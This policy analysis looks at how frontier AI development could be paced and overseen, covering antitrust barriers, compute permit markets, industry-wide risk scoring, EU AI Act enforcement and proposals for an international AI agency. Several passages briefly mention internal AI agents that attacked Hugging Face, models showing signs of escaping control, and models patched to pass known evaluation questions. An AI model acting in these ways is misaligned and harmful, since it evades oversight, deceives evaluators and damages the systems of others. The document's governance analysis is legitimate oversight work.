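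Suppose five developers use 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units of computing power for training, and they agree to cut the total from 100 to 80 while keeping each developer's share fixed. The largest would then get 32 units and the smallest 4. The smallest could no longer increase its share by buying more computing power, and a sixth company would have no quota unless the five gave it one.

A judge could easily find that an agreement among developers to slow down is a cartel. Such an agreement also favours whichever company is ahead when they sign it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down.

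For private companies, the limits that are easiest to count and divide carry the most legal risk to negotiate under competition law. Tuna quotas do not raise this problem because governments agree on them. A body made up only of American developers would face less risk if it agreed on tests, and perhaps on release gates.

### Guidance, a waiver, or officials in the room

In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Its summary, *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), does not identify who gave which answer. Some wanted no exemption. One of them thought a standards organisation could work within existing law, and another preferred the government to regulate AI directly. The most common answer was that companies need guidance from the antitrust agencies, but not an exemption.

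Guidance could be general or could deal with one plan at a time. A company can describe a proposal to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue, or it can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer requests about public health within seven days, so they can move quickly when they want to. But neither kind of answer stops customers or state attorneys general from suing. One of the Chamber's experts worried that if the agencies started to weigh safety against competition, other industries would ask them to weigh other social goals.

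In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in force since 2000, without replacing them. By late June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants any new guidelines to say when a pausing arrangement would come under the rule of reason. Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2024.

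Amodei has asked for something stronger. A footnote in his September essay mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", according to Holland & Knight. A waiver that also stopped private lawsuits would need an act of Congress. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether even a narrow waiver would strengthen the biggest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

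The common release gate has the strongest case for a waiver from competition law, since the shared test hardly needs one and the compute quotas probably should not get one. A narrow waiver might expire after two years, exclude any discussion of prices, customers or market shares, and cover only safety conditions that an outside body has published, though the companies would still choose the conditions.

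Government-run talks would deal with part of that problem. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held such talks with medical suppliers in 2020 under the Defense Production Act. Officials ran the meetings, and companies that followed the agreed plan had a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general first had to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. A similar arrangement for AI would let developers discuss a release gate with an official present. But it would depend on an administration whose president has dismissed the idea of slowing down.

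Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require the pause. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and the law would also bind a developer that refused to join any agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple mandate, a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their computing power to run models rather than improve them.

Amodei now relies mainly on legislation as well. He wants federal law to set a minimum and let states demand more. But Diario TI notes that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight whatever its chief executive writes. Anthropic's position will become clear to Congress when the company has to support or oppose a particular bill.

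## Tradable permits and rising safeguards: two proposals for limiting computing power and risk

When a government sets a limit on computing power, developers do not have to agree on one among themselves, which removes most of their risk under competition law. The government still has to divide the limit among developers. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposes leaving much of that division to a market. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, was giving his own view, not the Forum's. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which followed in July, borrows from bank regulation instead. Mehta's plan, which like Christoph's has not been tried, does not divide a total but requires large developers to add safeguards when AI capabilities rise quickly across the industry.

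### A cap on training, with a price on risk

The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. The market caps total emissions, and power stations and factories need a permit for each tonne they emit. A plant that can cut its emissions cheaply can sell its spare permits to one that cannot. At first there were too many permits and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph says that emissions under the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, although some of that fall would probably have happened anyway.

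For AI, a regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their computing power and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total computing power for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits according to the formula

permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier.

Independent evaluations help set the multiplier, which falls when a developer shows stronger safeguards and a lower risk of misuse. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the system.

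Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits. Developer A plans to use 60 units of computing power at a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 48 permits. Developer B plans to use 40 units at a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 60. Together they need 108 permits, 8 more than the regulator issued.

B could improve its safeguards until its multiplier falls to 1.3. It would then need only 52 permits, and both runs would fit in full. Otherwise, B could cut its run by 5.3 units, or A could cut its own by 10. A would have to cut more because each unit of its run uses fewer permits.

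A cap on permits, like the Montreal Protocol's cap on weighted tonnes, does not fix the physical quantity. The 100 permits would cover 125 units of computing power if every developer had a multiplier of 0.8, but only about 67 if every developer had 1.5. This variation is reasonable as long as the multipliers track risk. But if evaluators gradually became more lenient, the limit would loosen without anyone voting to change it.

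### Who gets the permits

Trading determines which developer cuts back. Suppose each unit of computing power is worth $2 million to A and $6 million to B. A permit is worth $2.5 million to A (2 ÷ 0.8) and $4 million to B (6 ÷ 1.5), so B outbids A. B trains at full size, and A shrinks its run to 50 units.

The regulator could auction the permits, allocate them by past use or divide them equally. In the table's example, A used 70% of the computing power in the previous period and permits sell for $2.5 million each.

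| Method | A starts with | B starts with | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 0 | 0 | A pays the regulator $100 million and B pays it $150 million |
| Past use | 70 permits | 30 permits | B pays A $75 million |
| Equal shares | 50 permits | 50 permits | B pays A $25 million |

A ends up with 40 permits and B with 60 under all three methods, so the choice of method affects only who gets the money. Christoph expects auctions and would spend the revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a related plan by Larsen and colleagues, in which governments would auction permits to build computing capacity or robots and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Because builders would have to buy permits before building the machines, the payment would be harder to evade than a later tax. *AI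 Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes a market, but its aims are efficiency and wider access rather than safety.

The result in the table depends on A being willing to sell. Carbon permits are traded among thousands of plants, most of whose owners have no reason to harm one another, whereas the handful of frontier AI developers are direct rivals. Under allocation by past use, A could keep all 70 permits and leave B with enough for only 20 units. Refusing to sell would make sense if it won A customers worth more than the $75 million from selling. A regulator would probably have to limit how many permits one developer could hold.

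Even when trading works, the safer developer in this example shrinks its run while the riskier one, B, trains at full size. Christoph argues that a market allocates scarce computing power to its most valuable uses, but value here means what a developer will pay. B's payment for its higher multiplier may or may not compensate the public for the extra risk.

The price also determines how much a developer gains from becoming safer. At $2.5 million a permit, each reduction of 0.1 in B's multiplier saves B 4 permits, or $10 million. But once the multiplier falls to 1.3, the shortage disappears, the price can fall to almost nothing, and neither developer saves money by improving further. A cap set too high would have the same effect from the start, as it did in the early carbon market.

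### What a multiplier would have to measure

Developers need permits before they train a model, but evaluators can only test the model afterwards. The first multiplier would therefore have to be based on the developer's earlier models and the safeguards it promises. Christoph does not say how wide the range of multipliers should be or what happens if a finished model is more dangerous than expected.

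The estimate would also be rough. If evaluators could only place B's multiplier between 1.2 and 1.8, B would need between 48 and 72 permits. That 24-permit range is three times the shortage the market is supposed to resolve.

The formula also assumes that risks add up in proportion to computing power. One run of 100 units needs as many permits as ten runs of 10 units at the same multiplier, although the large run might produce an ability that none of the small ones would. Trading could make such large runs more likely. If A bought all 100 permits, it could train a model on 125 units, about twice what it had planned. The regulator could prevent this with a separate cap on the size of any one run.

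Permits for training also do little to limit deployment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. A developer that had used up its permits could still run as many copies of its models as its chips allowed. It could also let them work longer on each problem, which can improve results without new training. When permits expire at the end of a period, developers keep the models they trained under those permits.

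Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and wants permits to work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. That seems right, since a developer with enough money to buy its way past a bad multiplier should not be able to do the same with a failed safety test.

### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed cap on computing power becomes weaker as developers find better algorithms and data. Researchers measure this with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a constant cap of 100 units allows the equivalent of 300 after one year and 900 after two. To hold effective compute steady, the regulator has to cut the cap by two thirds each year, to about 33 and then 11.

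The threefold figure is a common estimate from 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to show that a model needing 10,000 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 from a weighted average, but a median of the same data gives 16.

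In February 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a review of these estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how much the answer depends on which models are used to estimate it. They put 179 models on a single capability scale using scores from 38 tests. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs, they needed to know how much extra computing power improves capability, and they could estimate this from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of the families imply fourfold or fivefold efficiency gains each year, and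 the third implies twentyfold gains. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain each year.

The table starts from a cap of 100 units.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after a year if the cap stays at 100 | Cap that would keep effective compute at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 200 | 50 |
| 3 times | 300 | 33 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 600 | 17 |
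| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 5,000 | 2 |

A regulator that picked the wrong row could set the cap far too high or too low. If it assumed a threefold gain and cut the cap to 33 when the true gain was tenfold, effective compute would still more than triple. If it assumed a tenfold gain when the true gain was twofold, effective compute would fall by 80%, and developers would have good reason to complain.

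A constant cap would still slow progress. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, the best models had been improving by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that with computing power held constant, capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half the usual rate. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 points, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the usual rate.

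A cap might also slow the discovery of better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale. Over ten years, better algorithms made very small training runs perhaps 20 times as efficient, less than the gain from better hardware, but made large runs thousands of times as efficient. If developers could no longer make their runs bigger, they might gain much less from new methods than the estimates above suggest. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the figures for large runs are extrapolations.

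An earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), suggests otherwise. It examined 36 improvements that the developers of two leading open models had used. Researchers could still have made about half of them under a cap equal to the computing power used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The study counts only the experiments in published papers, so it misses failed attempts and the secret work of the largest laboratories. Still, Christoph's permits would apply only to high-stakes runs, not small experiments, so they are unlikely to stop algorithms from improving.

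In principle, the members of an oversight body could agree on a rule that divides the cap each year by the latest measured gain. The cuts would be severe by the standards of other bodies. Even at the threefold rate, the rule would cut the cap by two thirds every year, whereas the tuna formula can lower the eastern limit by at most 35% every three years. Measuring the gain would also require testing what models can do, which a limit on computing power was supposed to avoid.

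Leaving the cap unchanged when members deadlock would therefore loosen it in effect. It would be better for the cap to fall by an agreed fraction each year unless the members voted to keep it. Permits should also expire, because at the threefold rate, a permit saved for a year would allow three times as much effective compute.

### Counting what the computers are doing

Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter computing power by the hour. The meter shows how long the chips ran, but a permit system also requires information about what they were doing. Otherwise, a developer could record a training run as ordinary customer use.

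Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest keeping those accounts by having each company log every job on its machines, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That error is small for most purposes, but in the example with A and B it would nearly equal the whole shortage. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research needs such accounts, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden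 work on machines that nobody was watching.

Larsen and Dean would use the accounts to limit the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts the share it spends on this research from 64% to 19% and raises the share it spends on serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, by about a year.

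This slows development by encouraging deployment, since the company in the example more than doubles its computing power for customers. That may be a good tradeoff for someone worried mainly about self-improving AI, but a poor one for someone worried about hackers using today's models. Because the cap limits only the share of computing power used for research, a company that doubled its chips could also do twice as much research and stay at 15%.

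### Why look at the whole industry

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound by itself. They paid less attention to the risk that many banks could lose money on the same thing at once. The later Basel III reforms required banks to hold more capital against risky assets and added "macro-prudential" rules, which apply to the financial system as a whole.

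Mehta thinks AI regulation has the same gap. In the earlier example of five developers, each had a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance that two or more developers have one in the same year is only about 0.4%. If all the risk comes from a flaw in a shared tool, the chance that all five have an accident together is 2%. Checking each developer separately would give the same 2% in both cases.

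Mehta's system would cover AI that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Internal models are often more capable than released ones, and most product rules do not apply to them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal. Mehta leaves external releases for a later phase.

The system has two layers, and the first handles warnings. Company staff, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report four kinds of problem: capabilities with dangerous uses, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and faults in a model's goals or safety training. A government coordinator would rank the reports and pass them to one of four expert groups, each with a prepared plan that might include cutting off a model's network access. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the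 reports and CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, do the technical work.

The groups would include government evaluators, outside experts and rotating company staff subject to recusal rules. Mehta also wants an oversight board with seats for laboratories and civil society, but does not say how many seats each would get or how the board would vote.

### Scoring a model

The second layer ties a developer's required safeguards to three scores, which Mehta demonstrates on an invented research agent called Model X. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do:

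exposure = C × A × R.

C is the effective compute used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1. For Model X the best estimates are 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, 0.70 and 0.15, so its exposure is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the coordinator uses the high end of the likely range for A and R, 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the exposure to about 6.4 × 10²⁵.

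The second score counts hours of testing, weighted by how independent the testers are and how much access they have. The company's own team did 1,200 of Model X's 1,680 hours, and each of those counts as 0.3. With all weights applied, the total is 588. The third score measures whether the model keeps behaving safely under pressure.

| Score | Model X | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top risk tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
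| Cumulative Red-Team Hours (weighted) | 588 | At least 1,000 for the top tier |
| Alignment Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 for the top tier |

Model X is therefore in the top tier and fails both of that tier's safety thresholds. The company must isolate the model further from the network and stop it from changing code that other products use, pending an independent audit. The company also cannot give the agent more users or tools, and must arrange more independent testing before the coordinator reconsiders the tier.

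These rules reward openness. If full disclosure confirmed the best estimates, Model X would drop out of the top tier. An hour of testing by a national AI safety institute counts as 1 with full access to the model's internals, but only 0.4 through an ordinary outside connection with raised usage limits. The company is 412 weighted hours short, which the institute could supply in 412 hours with full access or 1,030 through the outside connection. The weakness of counting hours is that a slow team earns more credit than a quick one that finds the same faults. Mehta would discount repeated work but has not settled how.

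### Tightening the rules for everyone

Mehta would also place whole companies in a higher tier if their failure could harm the rest of the industry, much as Basel III does with the largest banks. These companies would face stricter requirements for all their models.

The coordinator would use a Capability Surge Index to decide when to tighten the rules across the industry. The index combines recent growth in those companies' total exposure, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the rate of improvement on standard tasks for agents. If it rose sharply, the coordinator might raise the minimum for testing from 1,000 weighted hours to 1,500 (a hypothetical increase). Model X would then be 912 hours short instead of 412, although neither the model nor its company had changed. A model that crossed a danger threshold declared in advance could trigger tighter controls immediately.

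The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could leave the rules unchanged. This lets the coordinator use judgement when the index is misleading, but it also means that the existing rules continue if the coordinator is slow or under political pressure.

The index can mismeasure growth because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If the leading system became twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would halve and the model would fall out of the top tier without becoming any safer. If every company's system became twice as autonomous at the same time, none of the autonomy scores would change. The index is meant to detect that kind of shared rise, but only the capability tests would be likely to show it. A fixed scale would avoid both problems.

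Mehta's tiers use effective compute, so they would not need to fall every year as a cap on raw computing power would. But they also depend on an uncertain estimate of the efficiency gain from algorithms, and his example gives a range for autonomy and reach but not for C.

Requirements would relax when progress slowed. Mehta argues that rules that can loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. Bank regulators have a further reason to lower capital requirements in a downturn, because doing so keeps banks lending. That reason has no close equivalent in AI, and a model that was dangerous during a surge in progress is just as capable afterward. It would be safer to relax only the requirements that testing had shown to be unnecessary.

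### What Mehta has specified

The formulas for exposure and testing hours, the types of report and the responses to Model X are specific enough for others to criticise, but every threshold is illustrative. Mehta has not chosen the tests behind the robustness score, the index level that should prompt action or how much rules should tighten. His paper contains no experiments.

He proposes starting with exercises in which one team stages an incident, such as an insider stealing a model or a sudden rise in capability at several laboratories, and another responds. Observers would measure how long the response took and whether companies adopted the recommended fixes. The exercises would test the warning system fairly well, but they would provide much less evidence on whether a company with a high exposure score is more likely to cause harm, which is difficult to check without a record of accidents.

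Mehta expects companies to manipulate the scores, as banks have done with their own estimates of risk. To counter this, he proposes standard scoring tables, publishing each company's figure beside the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. He also warns that a government could use the reports for surveillance or to punish companies it dislikes, so he wants legal limits on their use and a requirement that lawmakers periodically renew the system.

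The scheme would have to be voluntary for now, because neither of the two American agencies can require companies to report AI incidents. Mehta notes that CAISI's current role emphasises standards and innovation. He also admits that the scores could give false assurance, because they resemble bank ratios but lack the accounting records that let an auditor check a bank.

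## Regulators acting together: the EU AI Act and proposals for an international body

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has had the power to demand information from AI developers and order a dangerous model off the European market. These powers are firmer than those of the American agencies in Mehta's scheme. They come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company in the world that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) in the EU.

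No international body above the EU has similar powers. In the autumn of 2026, more than twenty governments called for one, and the idea was usually compared to nuclear inspection.

### Who decides and who only advises

The European Commission makes the binding decisions about general-purpose models. One of its departments, the AI Office, gathers the evidence and runs the evaluations. A board with one representative from each of the 27 member states and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts recruited by the Commission both give advice. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

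| Decision | Who makes it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the computing threshold | The Commission | The European Parliament or the member states' governments can veto the change |
| Set the procedure for evaluations | The Commission | A committee of member states votes on the draft |
| Single out a model as especially risky | The Commission | The panel can raise the alarm, and the developer can ask for a reassessment |
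| Evaluate a model | The AI Office | The AI Office must consult the board first, and the panel can prompt it to act |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission | The AI Office must inform the board |
| Fine a developer | The Commission | The developer can reply beforehand and go to the EU's courts afterwards |

Member states therefore have more control over the rules than over individual cases. The Commission could leave a model on sale even if most of the board wanted it withdrawn. This is far from a co-equal board, but it avoids the kind of stalemate that closed Puget Sound to salmon fishing, because the Commission can act against a model without anyone's agreement. The default still favours deployment. The Commission may act on a warning from the panel but does not have to, and the model stays on the market unless it does.

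Centralizing the decision also gives outsiders a single place to apply pressure. The Commission both enforces the EU's digital laws and negotiates trade for the whole EU. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". An official considering an order against an American AI model would have to expect a similar response.

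### One model, from the threshold to a ban

Suppose a Californian developer plans to train a model, M, with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over 90 days and then sell it in Europe. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. If training runs at a steady speed, M will pass that threshold on day 30.

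The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because this developer planned the run in advance, its notice could be due before training begins. The American FRONTIER Act would not cover M, because the July version of the bill starts at 10²⁶.

With the notice, the developer can argue that M has unusual features that make it safe despite its size, for example if it predicts the weather extremely well but can do little else. The developer must prove this. If it doesn't support its arguments well enough, the Commission must reject them and M keeps its classification, according to the text of the law reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

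The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require the developer to get permission before release, so the Commission would normally step in only after customers had begun to use the model.

Suppose that two months after the launch, members of the scientific panel find that M can break into company networks unaided. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The Commission informs the board and may then use its powers. It can start by demanding documents. The AI Office can also run its own evaluation of M after consulting the board, and the European Commission's *Article 92* cites a panel alert as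 a particular reason to do so.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows evaluators access to M's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are testing. Otherwise, the developer could see the questions and patch M to answer those particular ones well.

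The Commission can bring in outside experts, but it must consider any contracts those experts have had with developers over at least the previous year. It may appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which saves time. However, a member who had supported the alert about M could then be asked to judge whether it was right, so the Commission would do better to choose one who had not worked on the alert.

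If the evaluation confirms the danger, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall M. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that a case can also end in a settlement. If the developer designs an access tier that lets only vetted security firms use M for hacking tasks, and offers to adopt it, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and take no further action.

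If the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage, it can act faster by ordering interim measures that keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. But it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. A developer that had run every test and filed every report the Act requires might be hard to stop this way, even if its model turned out to be dangerous.

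Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% is only €6 million.

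All these steps assume that M is on the European market or about to enter it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal training and tests, where the Commission's authority is much less clear.

### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts itself under powers lawmakers have given it. Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. A majority of all members of Parliament can block the change, and so can a qualified majority of governments, which depends on both the number of states and their populations. If neither objects in time, the new threshold takes effect.

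This default makes revision fairly easy once the Commission has proposed it, because only opponents have to assemble a majority. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, supporters of an adjustment need two thirds of the votes. But the Commission has no fixed review date or formula for revising the threshold. By law, it must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

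The threshold was still 10²⁵ calculations in the official text of July 27, 2026, two years after the law took effect, although algorithms had improved a good deal. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could match the abilities of a 10²⁵ model from August 2024 with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations in August 2026. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the developer would need only 10²³. Either model would be as capable as one the law presumed risky in 2024, but its developer would not have to notify anyone on the basis of computing power.

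Cheaper hardware creates the opposite problem, because as more companies can afford 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold covers ordinary models that are well behind the frontier. No single threshold can fix both errors, since lowering it would bring in many harmless models along with the efficient ones, and raising it to exempt the ordinary models would also exempt more of the dangerous ones.

The law offers two ways around this. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the Commission could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. The Commission can also single out a model below the threshold, for example because of its number of users or its access to tools, and the panel can suggest models for this. Singling out models one at a time takes staff, though, and works only if somebody notices the model. The American FRONTIER bill is less flexible,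 because lowering its thresholds would take a new act of Congress.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the office.

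One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

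These requests seem to be the only use of the new powers over general-purpose models that had become public by early December. This start is modest but reasonable, since the AI Office generally has to ask for documents before it can test whether a developer is complying. The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in much the same way. It opened proceedings against X within months and against several other companies later, and according to Christoph, none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

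The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with silence to the attack on Hugging Face, which became public shortly before the powers took effect. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to act firmly, thought that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In early December, about two months of that period remained.

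A shortage of staff may limit it more than a lack of will. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If they were split evenly among nine developers, four people would check each developer's models, which hundreds of engineers had built. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. The outside experts help, but they are also few, and the developers want to hire them too.

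The Commission can easily decide which companies to check first by looking at who has signed the voluntary code of practice, which spells out how to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signing therefore saves companies work, though it does not reduce their legal duties.

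### An agency that inspects and a treaty that withholds chips

The EU can enforce its law because developers want to sell to Europeans. An international body would need another source of leverage over governments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, identifies the supply of advanced chips as one such source and proposes four institutions that build on one another.

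The first is regulation inside each country. Developers would have to tell the government about large training runs in advance, and in time might need its approval for them. They would also have to protect their models from theft, report how they use their data centres and, eventually, get permission to release a high-risk model. That last requirement would go further than the EU's law.

An International AI Agency would then make the national systems consistent with one another and check that governments were applying them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants for signs that a country is diverting material to weapons. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the existing network of government institutes that test models.

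A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips as a penalty for not having a regulatory system certified by the agency. A government could likewise stop domestic companies that refused oversight from building up large stocks of chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint public-private project with tight security, instead of leaving them to separate companies.

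Inspectors could catch hidden training runs with a method that Belfield takes from earlier work. An auditor sends a small mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. If a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips, the chance that a random test of 100 chips includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 chips, it is over 99%. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets but also means that a late answer only justifies a closer look.

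Chips are a better target for this kind of control than most nuclear equipment. According to Belfield, each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. The threat is weaker, however, if a country can get chips another way. For example, if imported chips are worth $10 billion a year to a country and accepting inspections costs it $1 billion, mostly in delays, it will join. But if it can make or smuggle chips that provide 95% of that value, it will stay out, because doing so costs it only $500 million.

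The design resembles the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, but it provides little leverage over the countries that make the chips or the machines that produce them. Those countries would also have to agree on whom to cut off. The National reports that Amodei supports a new measure to limit China's access to chips, but that it has met opposition in the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

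Voting would be just as delicate. The IAEA's board has 35 countries, with some seats reserved for those most advanced in nuclear technology, and it usually decides by simple majority. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The IAEA could not impose sanctions itself, and any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed them. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China, which have the leading developers, could veto sanctions against themselves because both are permanent members.

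China would have a further reason for doubt, because it might see the joint project as a rival alliance building the most powerful models while asking everyone else to accept inspectors. Belfield argues that the project would be more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a single country or by large technology companies, but leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase, when the allies could already have a large lead.

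He expects all this to take years or decades. He also says the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made large data centres less important. Later estimates of algorithmic progress suggest this is a serious weakness, though the largest developers still spend enormous sums on chips, so control over chips would matter for some time.

### The September call and the Paris Declaration

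Governments have come closest to asking for such an agency in a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders of Norway and Finland launched it on September 21, 2026, with signatures from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. A day later, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

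The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

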